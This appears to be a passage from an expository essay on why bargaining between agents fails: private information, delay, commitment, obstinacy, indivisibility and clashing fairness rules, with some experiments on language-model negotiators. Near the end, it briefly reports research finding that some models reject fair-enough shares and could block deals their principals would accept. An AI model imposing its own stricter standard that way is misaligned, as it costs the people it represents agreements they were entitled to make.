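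These percentages depend on the uniform distribution. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure secures at least half of the full surplus for any independent values, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had placed the guarantee between 32% and 74%. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025) cites a proof that the coin toss always secures at least 1/3.147 of the full surplus, or about 32%. Private information therefore need not destroy most of the value of trade if the two sides use a good procedure and play its better equilibria.

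### Delay as a way of sorting opponents

The double auction works only if the two sides can walk away from a deal they know is worthwhile. In the example above, the sealed prices reveal both values, so each side learns that a sale would create $20. A worthwhile deal fails in this way in 7 out of 32 negotiations. Real bargainers would be tempted to try again, and if they expected a second chance, they would bid differently the first time.

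The theorem still applies when the two sides can make more offers, because the waste can take the form of delay. If both sides discount the future at the same rate, a deal delayed until it has lost half its value is equivalent to a 50% chance of the same deal today.

The side without private information can use delay for screening, making a series of offers to find out whom it is facing. Suppose the seller has no costs, the buyer's value is $100 with a probability of 60% and $40 otherwise, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal to both sides by 10%. If the seller could commit to never changing its price, it would ask $100 and earn $60 on average. But after a refusal it would know that the buyer's value was $40 and would want to cut the price to $40. A buyer with a value of $100 who expects the cut will pay at most $46 now, since a gain of $54 today is as good as a gain of $60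 a round later. So the seller asks $46 and then $40, and earns $42 on average. The buyer with the lower value gets the better price by waiting, and loses less from the delay because it has less to gain from the deal.

If each round of delay reduces a deal's value by only 1%, the opening price falls to $40.60, and the delay wastes almost nothing. This is an instance of the Coase conjecture. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good loses its power if it can change its price quickly, because customers wait for the next cut. If buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the interest rate is 10% a year, a seller who can make only one offer asks $50. A seller who makes an offer every week opens at $4.20, and one who makes an offer every day opens at $1.63.

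The conjecture doesn't hold generally, so software that makes an offer every second can still waste a lot of time. It assumes that the buyer's willingness to accept a price doesn't depend on earlier offers. Without that assumption, when the buyer's value might be barely above the seller's cost, there are equilibria in which the seller lowers its price very slowly, because any faster cut would lead the buyer to expect the price to collapse. Delay can also persist when the secret concerns the quality of the item. When both sides have secrets, faster offers can make trade less likely. In some equilibria, a seller with low costs would earn almost nothing once it revealed them, so it imitates a seller with high costs. High-cost sellers must then hold out for a very long time to be believed, and the chance of any trade approaches zero as offers speed up. Other equilibria of the same kind of bargaining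 come close to the 84% limit, and the theory does not determine which one the agents will play.

The side with private information can also use delay as a signal. In a model by the economists Anat Admati and Motty Perry, an agent that refuses an offer chooses how long to wait before bargaining resumes. Suppose the same two buyers are possible, the seller thinks the higher value very likely, and rounds are short. The seller asks about $50. A buyer with a value of $100 accepts. A buyer with a value of $40 waits until the deal has lost 37.5% of its value, and then offers about $20. After a shorter wait, the offer would not be convincing, because a buyer with a value of $100 could gain more by waiting and offering $20 than the $50 it gains by accepting at once. With the full wait, imitation gains it only $80 × 0.625 = $50.

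Faster offers do not shorten this wait. The wait is odd because choosing it already reveals that the buyer's value is $40, and both sides would then prefer to settle immediately. Waiting therefore works as a signal only if the seller can't reach the buyer in the meantime. That might be hard to arrange for an AI agent that is always online, unless its principal can switch it off or bind it to a waiting period.

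Language models seem to delay more than private information requires. Liang and Xu had models bargain over a supply contract when only the buyer knew the level of demand. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Their deals captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay and 66.2% after it, while equilibrium play would have kept 96.4%. The size of that loss depends on the experiment's steep discounting, which could reduce a deal's value to an agent by as much as 60% per round. The most capable models took the most rounds but also found the best contracts.

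### When does disclosure help?

Revealing private information can solve the problem if the other side can verify it. Talk alone is not enough, because a buyer gains by claiming a low value whether or not it is true. Proof matters most when a seller knows more than the buyer about an item's quality.

Suppose a used laptop is worth between $0 and $1,000 to its owner, with every amount equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer who can't inspect it. At any price p, only owners who value their laptops below p will sell. Those laptops are worth p/2 to their owners on average, and so only 0.75p to the buyer, who would lose money on average at any price. In this example, which goes back to the economist George Akerlof, no voluntary procedure can produce trade without a subsidy, even though the buyer always values the laptop more than its owner does.

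If owners can prove quality cheaply, the problem may disappear through a process called unravelling. Suppose there are five equally common grades of laptop, worth $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500 to buyers. If every owner stays silent, buyers will pay the average, $300. The owner of a $500 laptop therefore proves its grade. The average among the remaining laptops falls to $250, so the owner of a $400 laptop does the same, and so on. In the end, only owners of $100 laptops have no reason to prove their grade, and buyers assume that any laptop without proof is worth $100.

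Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, 2015) tested this reasoning with 324 people. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time, but reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time. Senders with low numbers could earn more by staying silent because receivers were too trusting. Without feedback, receivers' average guess after silence was about 2.3, when in theory they should have guessed 1. When they learned the true number after each round, the average fell to 1.9.

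Unravelling can also fail if proof is expensive, or if the silent party may have no information to disclose. An AI agent whose principal never told it a reservation price cannot disclose one, so the other side can infer little from its silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds the case in which a speaker doesn't know what the audience would like to hear.

Even when disclosure makes trade efficient, it may not help the party that discloses. If the earlier buyer, whose value lies between $0 and $100, proves a value of $30, the seller asks $30 and the buyer gains nothing. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) shows that when a buyer facing a single seller can prove only their exact value or nothing, no buyer does better than under the uniform price of $50, and some may do worse.

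Partial proof works better. Suppose buyers can prove that their value lies in a range: $50 to $100, $25 to $50, $12.50 to $25, and so on. In each range, the seller's best price is the lowest value, so everyone buys. Buyers worth more than $50 still pay $50, and all the others get a deal they would have missed. The seller's average revenue rises from $25 to $33.33, and the buyer's average gain rises from $12.50 to $16.67. Ali and colleagues also find that all-or-nothing proof can be enough when sellers compete, because a buyer can show one seller how willing it is to go elsewhere. AI systems might also disclose a secret only on condition that the other side does not exploit it.

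Two sides can sometimes base a deal on a fact that nobody can prove today but everyone will be able to check later. For example, if a company's founder expects high profits and a buyer doubts them, they can make part of the price depend on next year's accounts. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) describes equilibria in which parties who can write such contracts always reach agreement.

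### What weakens the theorem

The waste falls quickly as traders are added. One trader among many rarely affects the price, so exaggerating mostly risks missing a good deal. If m buyers and m sellers submit prices and the market sets a price that balances supply and demand, each trader's exaggeration shrinks at least in proportion to 1/m, and the waste in proportion to 1/m². A market with ten times as many traders should waste roughly a hundredth as much. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2015) found that strategic behaviour made little difference even in small markets. Linking many issues in one negotiation can have a similar effect. But traders can't always be added, because some deals have only two possible parties, as when two states dispute a border.

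An outside subsidy can restore efficiency. In the example with values from 0 to 1, raising the surplus from 9/64 to 1/6 takes an average subsidy of 1/6. The sponsor pays 6.4 times the value of the extra trade, though the money goes to the traders and is not lost.

Joint ownership can help too. If two partners share an asset and their values for it are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one can buy out the other efficiently as long as neither owns more than about 79% of it. A partner who could end up buying or selling has less reason to exaggerate in one direction. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is also possible if the two sides are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a strong enough effect on what they will pay.

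The theorem can also fail when the two values are correlated. If a buyer with a high value usually faces a seller with a high cost, a mediator can test each report against the other. It can attach a side bet to the buyer's report on which the buyer, on average, breaks even if the report is true and loses money if it is false. With suitable bets, the mediator can get honest reports without paying for them. But the mediator must know exactly how the values are related, and if the correlation is weak, the bets may have to be far larger than the deal.

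## Why can agents fail to agree when nothing is hidden?

Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and each knows the other's values, alternatives and patience. They can still end up with nothing, because each one's best demand depends on what the other will demand.

### Too many equilibria

In Nash's demand game, both agents state their demands at the same time, and every exact division of the $100 is an equilibrium. If both agents expect the same division, neither can gain by demanding a different amount, but they can't work out from the theory which division to expect.

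Letting the agents talk first doesn't necessarily help. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, considers free-form haggling in which the agents lose almost nothing by waiting, as long as they agree before a deadline. Only one part of each agent's strategy then matters, the lowest share it can be bargained down to by the deadline, and the two agents' lowest shares work like demands. Rubinstein's model avoids the problem because offers follow a fixed order and the agents lose something with every refusal.

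A smaller version of the game shows how things go wrong. Each agent can demand either $60 or $40:

| | B demands $40 | B demands $60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands $40 | $40 each | $40 to A, $60 to B |
| A demands $60 | $60 to A, $40 to B | Nothing for either |

An agent that demands $40 always gets it, while one that demands $60 gets it only if the other side demands $40, and otherwise gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other side demands $40, demanding $60 has the higher expected payoff when 60p > 40, or p > 2/3. Suppose both agents put p at 80%. Each expects $48 from demanding $60, which makes it the better choice given what each believes, but because both demand $60, both get nothing.

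Accurate beliefs don't remove the risk. The game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each agent demands $60 with probability 1/3. Each correctly expects the other to demand $40 two times in three, so it has no reason to prefer either demand. One time in nine, both demand $60 and fail to agree. Four times in nine, both demand $40, which leaves $20 unclaimed. Each agent averages $40, the same as it would get by always demanding $40.

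Crawford describes experiments from around 1980 in which Alvin Roth and his colleagues found similar clashes. Pairs of people had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. An equal split of the tickets seemed fair, but so did giving 80 to the player with the smaller prize, which would give each player $4 on average. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the version of the experiment. Failure was most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one idea of fairness, or when they weren't sure what the other knew.

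Roth suggested treating these two divisions as the only possible demands. The method used for $60 and $40 then predicts impasse in 22.5% of pairs. His model fitted the early results well, though Crawford notes that a later, more comprehensive experiment counted against it.

### Tying one's own hands

An agent that could fix its own demand first, and prove it, would not have to guess. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer's power often comes from the ability to bind itself. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows the true figure, so a bluff won't work. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he will refuse it. If the seller would rather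 sell for $16,000 than keep the house, she has to accept.

The bet's weakness is that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. A more secure method is to send an agent who has no authority to pay more and whose board of directors can't meet for months. The principal of a software agent could do much the same by giving it a hard limit and going offline.

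The tactic fails when both sides use it at once. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, whose demands become binding as soon as they sign them. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they can't make a deal. He also pointed out that the party who can't receive messages has an advantage, because news of the other's commitment can't deter it from making its own. This gives both sides a reason to be unreachable, which makes a collision more likely. (AI systems might avoid some collisions by making their commitments conditional on each other's.)

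### When commitments collide

In 1982 Crawford turned Schelling's argument into a formal model. Two bargainers make demands without knowing how large a penalty they would face for backing down. If the demands clash, each learns its own penalty and then decides whether to accept the other's offer. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, works through a simple version in which the penalty is either zero or too large for backing down to be worth considering. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of whatever is left.

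Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of being stuck with its demand. If B demands $50, A could demand $50 too and be sure of getting it. But consider what happens if A demands $70:

- With a probability of 21%, only A is stuck. B gives in and A gets $70.
- With a probability of 21%, only B is stuck, and A accepts $50.
- With a probability of 49%, both can back down, and A gets $60.
- With a probability of 9%, both are stuck and get nothing.

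A averages $54.60, so it has a reason to abandon the even split. B can reason the same way. In one equilibrium, both demand $65, and each averages only $45.50 because of the 9% risk of impasse.

Dutta proves that when the chance of being stuck with a commitment is below 50%, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. When the chance is higher, some equilibria carry no such risk, because overreaching is too dangerous. Weak commitments can therefore make impasse harder to avoid than strong ones do.

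These results depend on how the model treats the costs. The risk of impasse remains even if both agents learn both costs, so secrecy doesn't cause it. But the risk disappears if both agents face the same cost, which can take any value in a range, and they learn it with a very small error. A higher demand then has the further drawback of making the other side more likely to hold firm, because they have less to gain from giving in.

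If the agents know from the start what backing down would cost, none of them makes a demand it expects to withdraw, because asking for less in the first place would avoid that cost. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) shows that each round then ends in either exact agreement or a standoff. Agents that would renegotiate any wasteful plan settle at once, but the model also has other equilibria in which agents start with extreme demands and soften them over time. Delay also occurs in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), where commitments wear off at random. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and settle when one side's commitment lapses.

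People who can commit to a demand can still reach agreement. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), one player proposed a division of €12 and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, both could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share. Both tended to commit to about half, and in the later rounds they captured almost all of the possible gains. Without commitments, responders kept refusing low offers, which wasted money. The ability to commit did little harm here because both players had the same division in mind, but agents in a less symmetric dispute may not.

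### Pretending to be immovable

Even a small chance that the other side cannot back down may cause delay. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) suppose that each bargainer is probably rational but might be an obstinate type, which always makes the same demand and refuses anything less. Both bargainers know the size of the prize and each other's patience, and are unsure only whether the other is obstinate.

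A rational agent has a reason to imitate the obstinate type, because the other side may then give in. If it makes any other offer, it reveals that it was pretending and soon has to concede. The result is what game theorists call a war of attrition, in which each agent either repeats its demand or gives in completely, and each would prefer the other to give in first.

Suppose A and B each demand $60 of the $100, each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and waiting costs both of them 1% of a deal's value per day. An agent that gives in now gets $40. Waiting one more day costs it 40 cents, and it gains $20 if the other side gives in that day. For waiting to be exactly worthwhile, the other side must give in with a probability of 2% per day:

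0.02 × $20 = $0.40

Each agent concedes at random, at a rate of 2% per day. If it conceded more often, the other agent would always wait, and if it conceded less often, the other would concede at once. The longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If neither has conceded after about 230 days, each is certain that the other is obstinate, and neither will ever concede. This happens in only one in 10,000 negotiations. One side usually concedes much sooner, after about 25 days on average, but the delay still destroys about a fifth of the value. A rational agent averages $40, the same as if it had conceded immediately.

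The waste shrinks if the agents can choose which obstinate type to imitate. If A demands $55 while B still demands $60, A's reputation for obstinacy grows faster than B's, so B has to give in immediately with a probability of about 40%. If the chance of obstinacy were one in a million instead of 1%, that probability would be 78%. Each agent therefore gains by demanding slightly less than the other, which pushes both towards $50. Abreu and Gul prove that as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, delay disappears, and that with enough types to imitate, the more patient agent gets proportionally more.

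For software, that chance may not be close to zero. Anyone can write a program that demands $60 and refuses everything else, and a flexible agent can easily behave like one.

### Optimism without secrets

Two agents can also disagree about the future when neither knows anything the other doesn't. Suppose A and B are splitting $100 that loses 30% of its value each day, and tomorrow is their last chance to agree. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer will get everything that is left, since the other can only accept or get nothing. A is certain that A will make the offer, and B is certain that B will. Each knows what the other believes and thinks it is wrong, so each expects to get $70 by waiting. A deal today would have to give each of them at least $70, but there is only $100 to split, so they wait, and one of them ends up with nothing.

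Economists have used this kind of reasoning since the 1930s to explain strikes and lawsuits. Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, shows that it depends on how soon bargaining must end. Suppose the same agents have four days, and each is always certain that it will make all the remaining offers:

- On day 4, the $100 is worth $34.30, and whoever makes the offer takes it all.
- On day 3, it is worth $49. Both expect $34.30 from waiting, so they can't agree.
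- On day 2, it is worth $70. Both still expect $34.30 from waiting, which adds up to $68.60, so a deal is just possible. Whoever makes the offer keeps $35.70.
- On day 1, each therefore expects only $35.70 from waiting. That adds up to $71.40, which is less than $100, so they agree at once.

Each agent's optimism limits what the other can expect to get. Agent A thinks it will make the offer on day 2, but it knows agent B will be too confident by then to accept much less than half. Yildiz proves that if both sides will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately.

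Whether two agents with these beliefs wait depends on how far away their last chance to agree is. If each round of delay reduces the value by only 1% and the last chance is 68 rounds away, they will wait until then and lose about half the value. If it is 69 rounds away, they agree at once, because each can hope for less than $50 by waiting.

The theorem also assumes that the agents don't expect to change their minds. Yildiz found in later work that optimists who expect the other side to learn from events will wait for those events to persuade it. The theorem also applies only to optimism about a future deal between the two agents. If a seller expects a better buyer and the buyer expects a better house, each can leave without the other's consent, so neither's optimism lowers the other's hopes.

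### Promises that will not be kept

Sometimes the agents can find a deal that both prefer over conflict, but one of them would later break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* examines cases in which the balance of power is about to change.

Suppose A and B share an income of $10 a year, and money a year from now is worth 90% as much as money today, so the whole stream is worth $100. Either side can start a fight, which destroys a fifth of the value and gives the remaining $80 to the winner. A would have a 70% chance of winning a fight this year, but from next year B would have a 70% chance.

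If A fights now, it gets 0.7 × $80 = $56 on average. To prevent this, B could let A have the whole $10 this year. But next year B will be able to get $56 by fighting, so it will never leave A more than $44, which is worth $39.60 today. The most B can credibly offer is therefore $49.60, which is less than $56, so A attacks. Both would do better if B let A have $6 a year forever, which would be worth $60 to A and leave B with $40 instead of the $24 it gets on average from the fight, but A knows that B would break this promise next year.

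Fighting is unavoidable in this model when the shift in power is greater than the surplus from peace. Here, peace saves $20, but the value of B's option to fight rises by $26.40, from $24 to $50.40 (next year's $56 in today's money). If B's chance of winning rose only to 60%, B could credibly offer A up to $56.80, just enough to prevent the attack. Borrowing or outside aid could also help, because B could then pay A more than $10 this year.

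Powell points to civil wars as evidence that hidden information doesn't fully explain conflict. A quarter of them last at least ten years, by which time both sides should know each other's strength well. But he calls the focus on commitment a research "bet" and admits that the shift in power needed for a commitment problem to cause war seems very large. A side that expects to become weaker can also spend more on arms, which would reduce the shift.

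AI Safety Book's *Conflict* lists power shifts among the factors that could lead AI agents to fight instead of negotiating. Two AI systems whose abilities grow at very different speeds might meet Powell's condition more easily than two states do.

### Goods that cannot be divided

Suppose A and B both want a painting that is worth $100 to each of them. If they fight over it, each has an even chance of winning and pays $20 in costs, so each expects $30. They can't cut the painting in half, and whoever goes without it would rather fight. Fearon considered indivisible goods as a possible explanation for war, but he thought they were rarely the cause, because most disputes involve several issues and leave room for side payments. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, adds that the two sides could also share control of the good.

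A coin toss would also be better than a fight, since each side would expect $50 from it. But the loser of the toss would then expect $30 from fighting, so it will fight unless something binds it to the result. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem.

If A takes the painting and pays B at the same moment, neither has to trust the other. Any payment between $30 and $70 would leave both at least as well off as fighting, so the painting no longer prevents a deal. But the agents still have to agree on the payment, and every amount in that range is an equilibrium of the demand game.

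## What happens when agents follow different rules of fairness?

Suppose A and B are again dividing $100, with utilities equal to A's dollars and the square root of B's. A's developer has trained it to hold out for the $66.67 it would get under Nash's solution, while B's developer has trained it to hold out for the $38.20 it would get under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The claims total $104.87, so both agents get nothing, even though each followed a reasonable rule and the two rules' divisions differ by only $4.87.

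If the agents swapped rules, they would not clash. A would ask for $61.80 and B for $33.33, which would leave $4.87 unclaimed. They clash when each follows the rule that gives it more, and a principal who can choose its agent's rule has an incentive to choose that one.

Normative disagreement occurs when agents insist on different but defensible rules for choosing among efficient deals. Stastny and colleagues, who use this term, tell a defensible demand from a selfish one by checking whether any impartial welfare function supports it. A welfare function is a formula that scores outcomes, such as the sum of the utilities. It is impartial if the score stays the same when the agents trade places. Suppose the only efficient deals give the two agents utilities of (15, 10) or (1, 11). The second agent prefers (1, 11), but no reasonable impartial formula would score it higher. Such a formula must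 give (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1), which is worse for both agents than (15, 10).

In a symmetric game, every impartial formula supports the same fair coin toss between the two agents' favourite deals. Normative disagreement therefore needs some asymmetry, such as the difference between A's and B's attitudes to risk.

### Where shared rules come from

People often avoid clashes between fairness rules because one deal stands out. Schelling called such a deal a focal point, meaning that each side expects the other to expect it. An even split is the usual example. When the parties differ in what they need or what they can gain, several deals may stand out, and something else has to lead them to expect the same one.

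In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young showed how a shared rule could develop from past bargaining. In his model, one population consists of agents like A and another of agents like B. In each round, one agent from each population plays the demand game in whole dollars. Neither knows the other's utility function. Each looks at a random sample of the other population's recent demands and makes the demand that would do best against it. Occasionally an agent makes a mistake and demands a random amount.

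Once every record shows a $50 split, the agents keep repeating it until a run of mistakes changes what they demand. Suppose some A agents mistakenly demand $51. A B agent that asks for $50 gets nothing from them, but one that asks for $49 gets it from every A agent. Asking for $49 reduces a B agent's utility by 1%, so it switches once the mistakes make up about 1% of its sample. If B agents make the mistakes instead, an A agent switches only when they reach 2% of its sample, because losing one dollar of its $50 reduces its utility by 2%. B agents therefore lower their demands after fewer mistakes, and the convention drifts in A's favour. The drift stops when A gets $67 and B gets $33, where both thresholds are about 1.5%.

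This is nearly Nash's split, and Zeuthen's haggling model reaches it by the same comparison of percentage losses. But Young's agents can reach it without understanding the rule or caring about fairness. Sampling more past deals also works like bargaining power in his model, because more mistakes are needed to make up 1% of a larger sample. If B agents sampled twice as many past deals as A agents, the convention would settle near an even split.

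The result depends on what kinds of mistakes agents make. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, compare four possibilities in a slightly different game, where both sides must name exactly the same split or get nothing:

| How agents depart from their best reply | Long-run norm | A's share of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake is equally likely | Kalai-Smorodinsky | $61.80 |
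| Agents only ask for too much, and every excessive demand is equally likely | Nash | $66.67 |
| Agents err in both directions, and costly mistakes are rarer | A new "Logit" solution | $56.16 |
| Agents only ask for too much, and costly mistakes are rarer | Egalitarian | $9.51 |

The egalitarian norm prevails in the last case because an agent with a poor deal loses little if an ambitious demand fails, so it makes more of them. The norm that lasts longest is the one that gives the worse-off agent the most to lose. (The last two shares depend on the units of B's utility, because these agents respond to the absolute size of a loss.) When Hwang and colleagues had people play the game, 83% of the departures were consistent with asking for too much, and people departed less often when they stood to lose more by it. They conclude that the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run norm of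 the four, though an experiment is far too short to show a norm evolving.

Two populations of learning agents with identical interests could therefore settle on different rules because they experiment differently. If mistakes are rare, a population may also stay for a very long time at whatever split it happened to reach first. Young notes in a later review that several other forces can hold a norm in place, including fear of sanctions and the wish to signal group membership.

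### Unfair conventions

The philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated a single population in which successful strategies spread. In a simple version, agents can demand a third, a half or two thirds of the prize. Most runs end with everyone demanding half. In the others, half the agents demand a third and half demand two thirds, and both kinds average a third of the prize. An agent that demanded half would succeed only against those demanding a third and would average a quarter, so demanding half can't spread, even though a third of the total value is wasted.

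This trap disappears if agents meet their own kind often enough. Suppose a fixed fraction of encounters pairs agents that make the same demand, and the rest are random. Once that fraction exceeds one in six, agents that demand half do better than the others and can spread.

O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, describes an objection to using such models to explain human fairness, which is that real societies are divided into groups. Fairness spreads in these models because it is an efficient way to share, but an unequal convention can be just as efficient when agents can see who belongs to which group.

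*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates bargaining between agents that remember recent encounters and demand $30, $50 or $70 of each $100. In one version, each agent carries a visible but meaningless tag, such as red or blue, and keeps separate memories of the two groups. If chance gives reds a few bad experiences with blues, reds begin to expect blues to demand $70, so their best reply is to ask for $30. Blues learn to expect that, which makes $70 their best demand. Every meeting between the groups then divides the full $100, and no individual can gain by asking for a different amount. These unequal norms can last for long periods, even though they may have started by chance. Other runs reach equal sharing, and some stay unsettled for a long time.

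Language models can also converge on an arbitrary choice. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and his colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The agents then took turns seeing everyone else's choice and choosing again. Most models tended to follow the majority, so small leads could grow until the whole group agreed. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents stopped reaching consensus at about 30 members, while groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached it at 1,000. No agent preferred one option to the other, so the experiment tested coordination, not bargaining. But it suggests that two separate groups could each settle on different options and then disagree when they met.

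### Agents trained apart

The early experiment on this problem is that of Stastny and colleagues, who trained small neural networks and other simple learning agents. Their basic game is a lopsided Bach or Stravinsky, which gives the agents 4 and 1 if both choose Bach and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. Three familiar rules recommend three different policies:

- The utilitarian rule recommends Bach, for a total of 5 instead of 4.
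- The egalitarian rule recommends Stravinsky, because the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1.
- Nash's rule recommends a coin toss, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5 instead of 4.

The other game is a modified Coin Game. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. One is a "cooperation coin", which the agents must step onto together to collect. The other is a "disagreement coin", which only the agent of the matching colour can collect. The agents earn the largest total by always taking the cooperation coin, but one of them benefits more from it. A rule based on equality as well as the total lets the agent that benefits less take a disagreement coin now and then.

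Some of the agents used a form of tit-for-tat. Each learned a cooperative policy that maximized a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy to use if its opponent stopped cooperating. One welfare function was the total reward, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality. The remaining agents used LOLA, a method with no explicit welfare function. A LOLA agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns.

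Stastny and colleagues then compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the two lopsided games, their cooperation fell slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents had no assigned welfare function, but those from different training runs still failed to coordinate in the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky because the runs had converged on different efficient outcomes.

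In the modified Coin Game, tit-for-tat made matters worse because neither agent could recognize the other's rule of fairness, though both rules were impartial. An agent that maximized the total payoff sometimes mistook the other's pursuit of equal payoffs for cheating and punished it.

### The price of flexibility

Stastny and colleagues tested a norm-adaptive policy as a remedy, meaning a policy that can follow different rules in different circumstances. In their version, an agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the other agent appears to be following another function in the set, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that none of its acceptable functions would explain.

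Their results for the modified Coin Game appear below. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two functions.

| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts: total only | Second agent accepts: equality only | Second agent accepts: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

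"Equality" here means the total minus the penalty for inequality. The two rules clash badly when the agents hold them one way, but hardly at all when the agents swap. This is probably because an agent that follows the rule favouring its opponent leaves room for a deal, which is also why A and B's clash disappeared when they swapped rules. In the bad case, making one agent flexible raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it is.

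But an opponent can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts both rules ends up following the equality rule whenever it meets an agent that accepts only that rule. Each agent would therefore like the other to be the flexible one, which makes the choice of whether to be flexible another bargaining problem.

An agent has more reason to insist on its own rule when the two agents' rules are further apart. Suppose each agent either insists on its own rule or is flexible and accepts either one, and two flexible agents toss a coin between their rules. If A's rule is Nash's and B's is Kalai and Smorodinsky's, insisting gains A only $2.43 on average when B is flexible, and loses it $61.80 when B also insists. A should therefore insist only if it is at least 96% sure that B is flexible. If A's rule is instead the utilitarian one, which gives it $99.75, and B's is the egalitarian one, which gives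 A $9.51, A should insist if it thinks the chance that B is flexible is above 17%.

Stastny and colleagues also show that an agent can't be fully safe from exploitation and still do well in a clash. Suppose that in their Bach or Stravinsky game, the first agent follows a policy built around Bach and the second follows one built around Stravinsky, and that each policy is an equilibrium when both agents follow it. The first agent can't get more than 2 per round from the clash. If it could, it would also gain by switching to the Bach policy when both agents were following the Stravinsky policy, so the Stravinsky policy would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, the second agent can't get more than 1. In A and B's dispute over the $100, the corresponding limits are $61.80 for A and $33.33 for B. These add up to $95.13, so two agents that refuse to be exploited waste at least $4.87, though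 they need not waste the whole $100.

These experiments were small and used very simple agents that knew each other's rewards. Real principals would often have to guess each other's rewards, which adds another way to mistake an honest disagreement for cheating.

### Do language models share a rule?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models agree on which divisions are fairer but disagree on which ones are good enough, even though developers train most of them on overlapping collections of human writing.

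In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and asked whether its share was acceptable. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who had been asked the same questions. Models and people ranked the standards of fairness in the same order. Envy-freeness, where nobody would rather have someone else's share, came first. A proportional share, here at least a quarter of the total by one's own valuation, came second.

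The models differed widely in how often they accepted shares that met a proportional standard exactly or approximately. When each participant saw only their own share, people accepted 80% of these shares, DeepSeek-70B 77%, GPT-5.6-Terra 33% and Gemma-3-27B 4%. When Han and colleagues revealed everyone's share, the most advanced models almost always accepted envy-free divisions and almost never those that met only a looser standard. Since many sets of indivisible items have no envy-free division, Han and colleagues warn that a strict model could block deals its principal would have accepted.

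Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that a model's rule also changed with the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often checked it against a proportional or envy-free standard. When asked whether they wanted to swap shares with another pirate, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free. Two copies of the same model could therefore apply different rules if their principals worded the task differently.

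*Outraged AI* (2025) found a similar strictness in older models that could pay to punish an unfair split. People punished more as the split became more unequal, while the models' punishment jumped as soon as a 15:15 split became 16:14 and then stayed high. An agent like that would treat even the small difference between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as a serious offence.

However, a model may state a strict standard of fairness and then abandon it in a negotiation, since the language models that Qian and colleagues studied accepted most of the offers they received. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes a setting closer to a real conflict between rules of fairness, in which two agents negotiate over scarce hospital resources and must give a moral justification for every proposal. No allocation in that scenario is best under every principle.

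Models do share one focal point, the even split, which prevents impasse but can be wasteful because it ignores what each side needs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different projects had to share resources, and both asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds. Another division would have improved the result in nearly half of those rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell back on equal splits in 15.9% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 10.7%.

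### Meeting below both ideas of fairness

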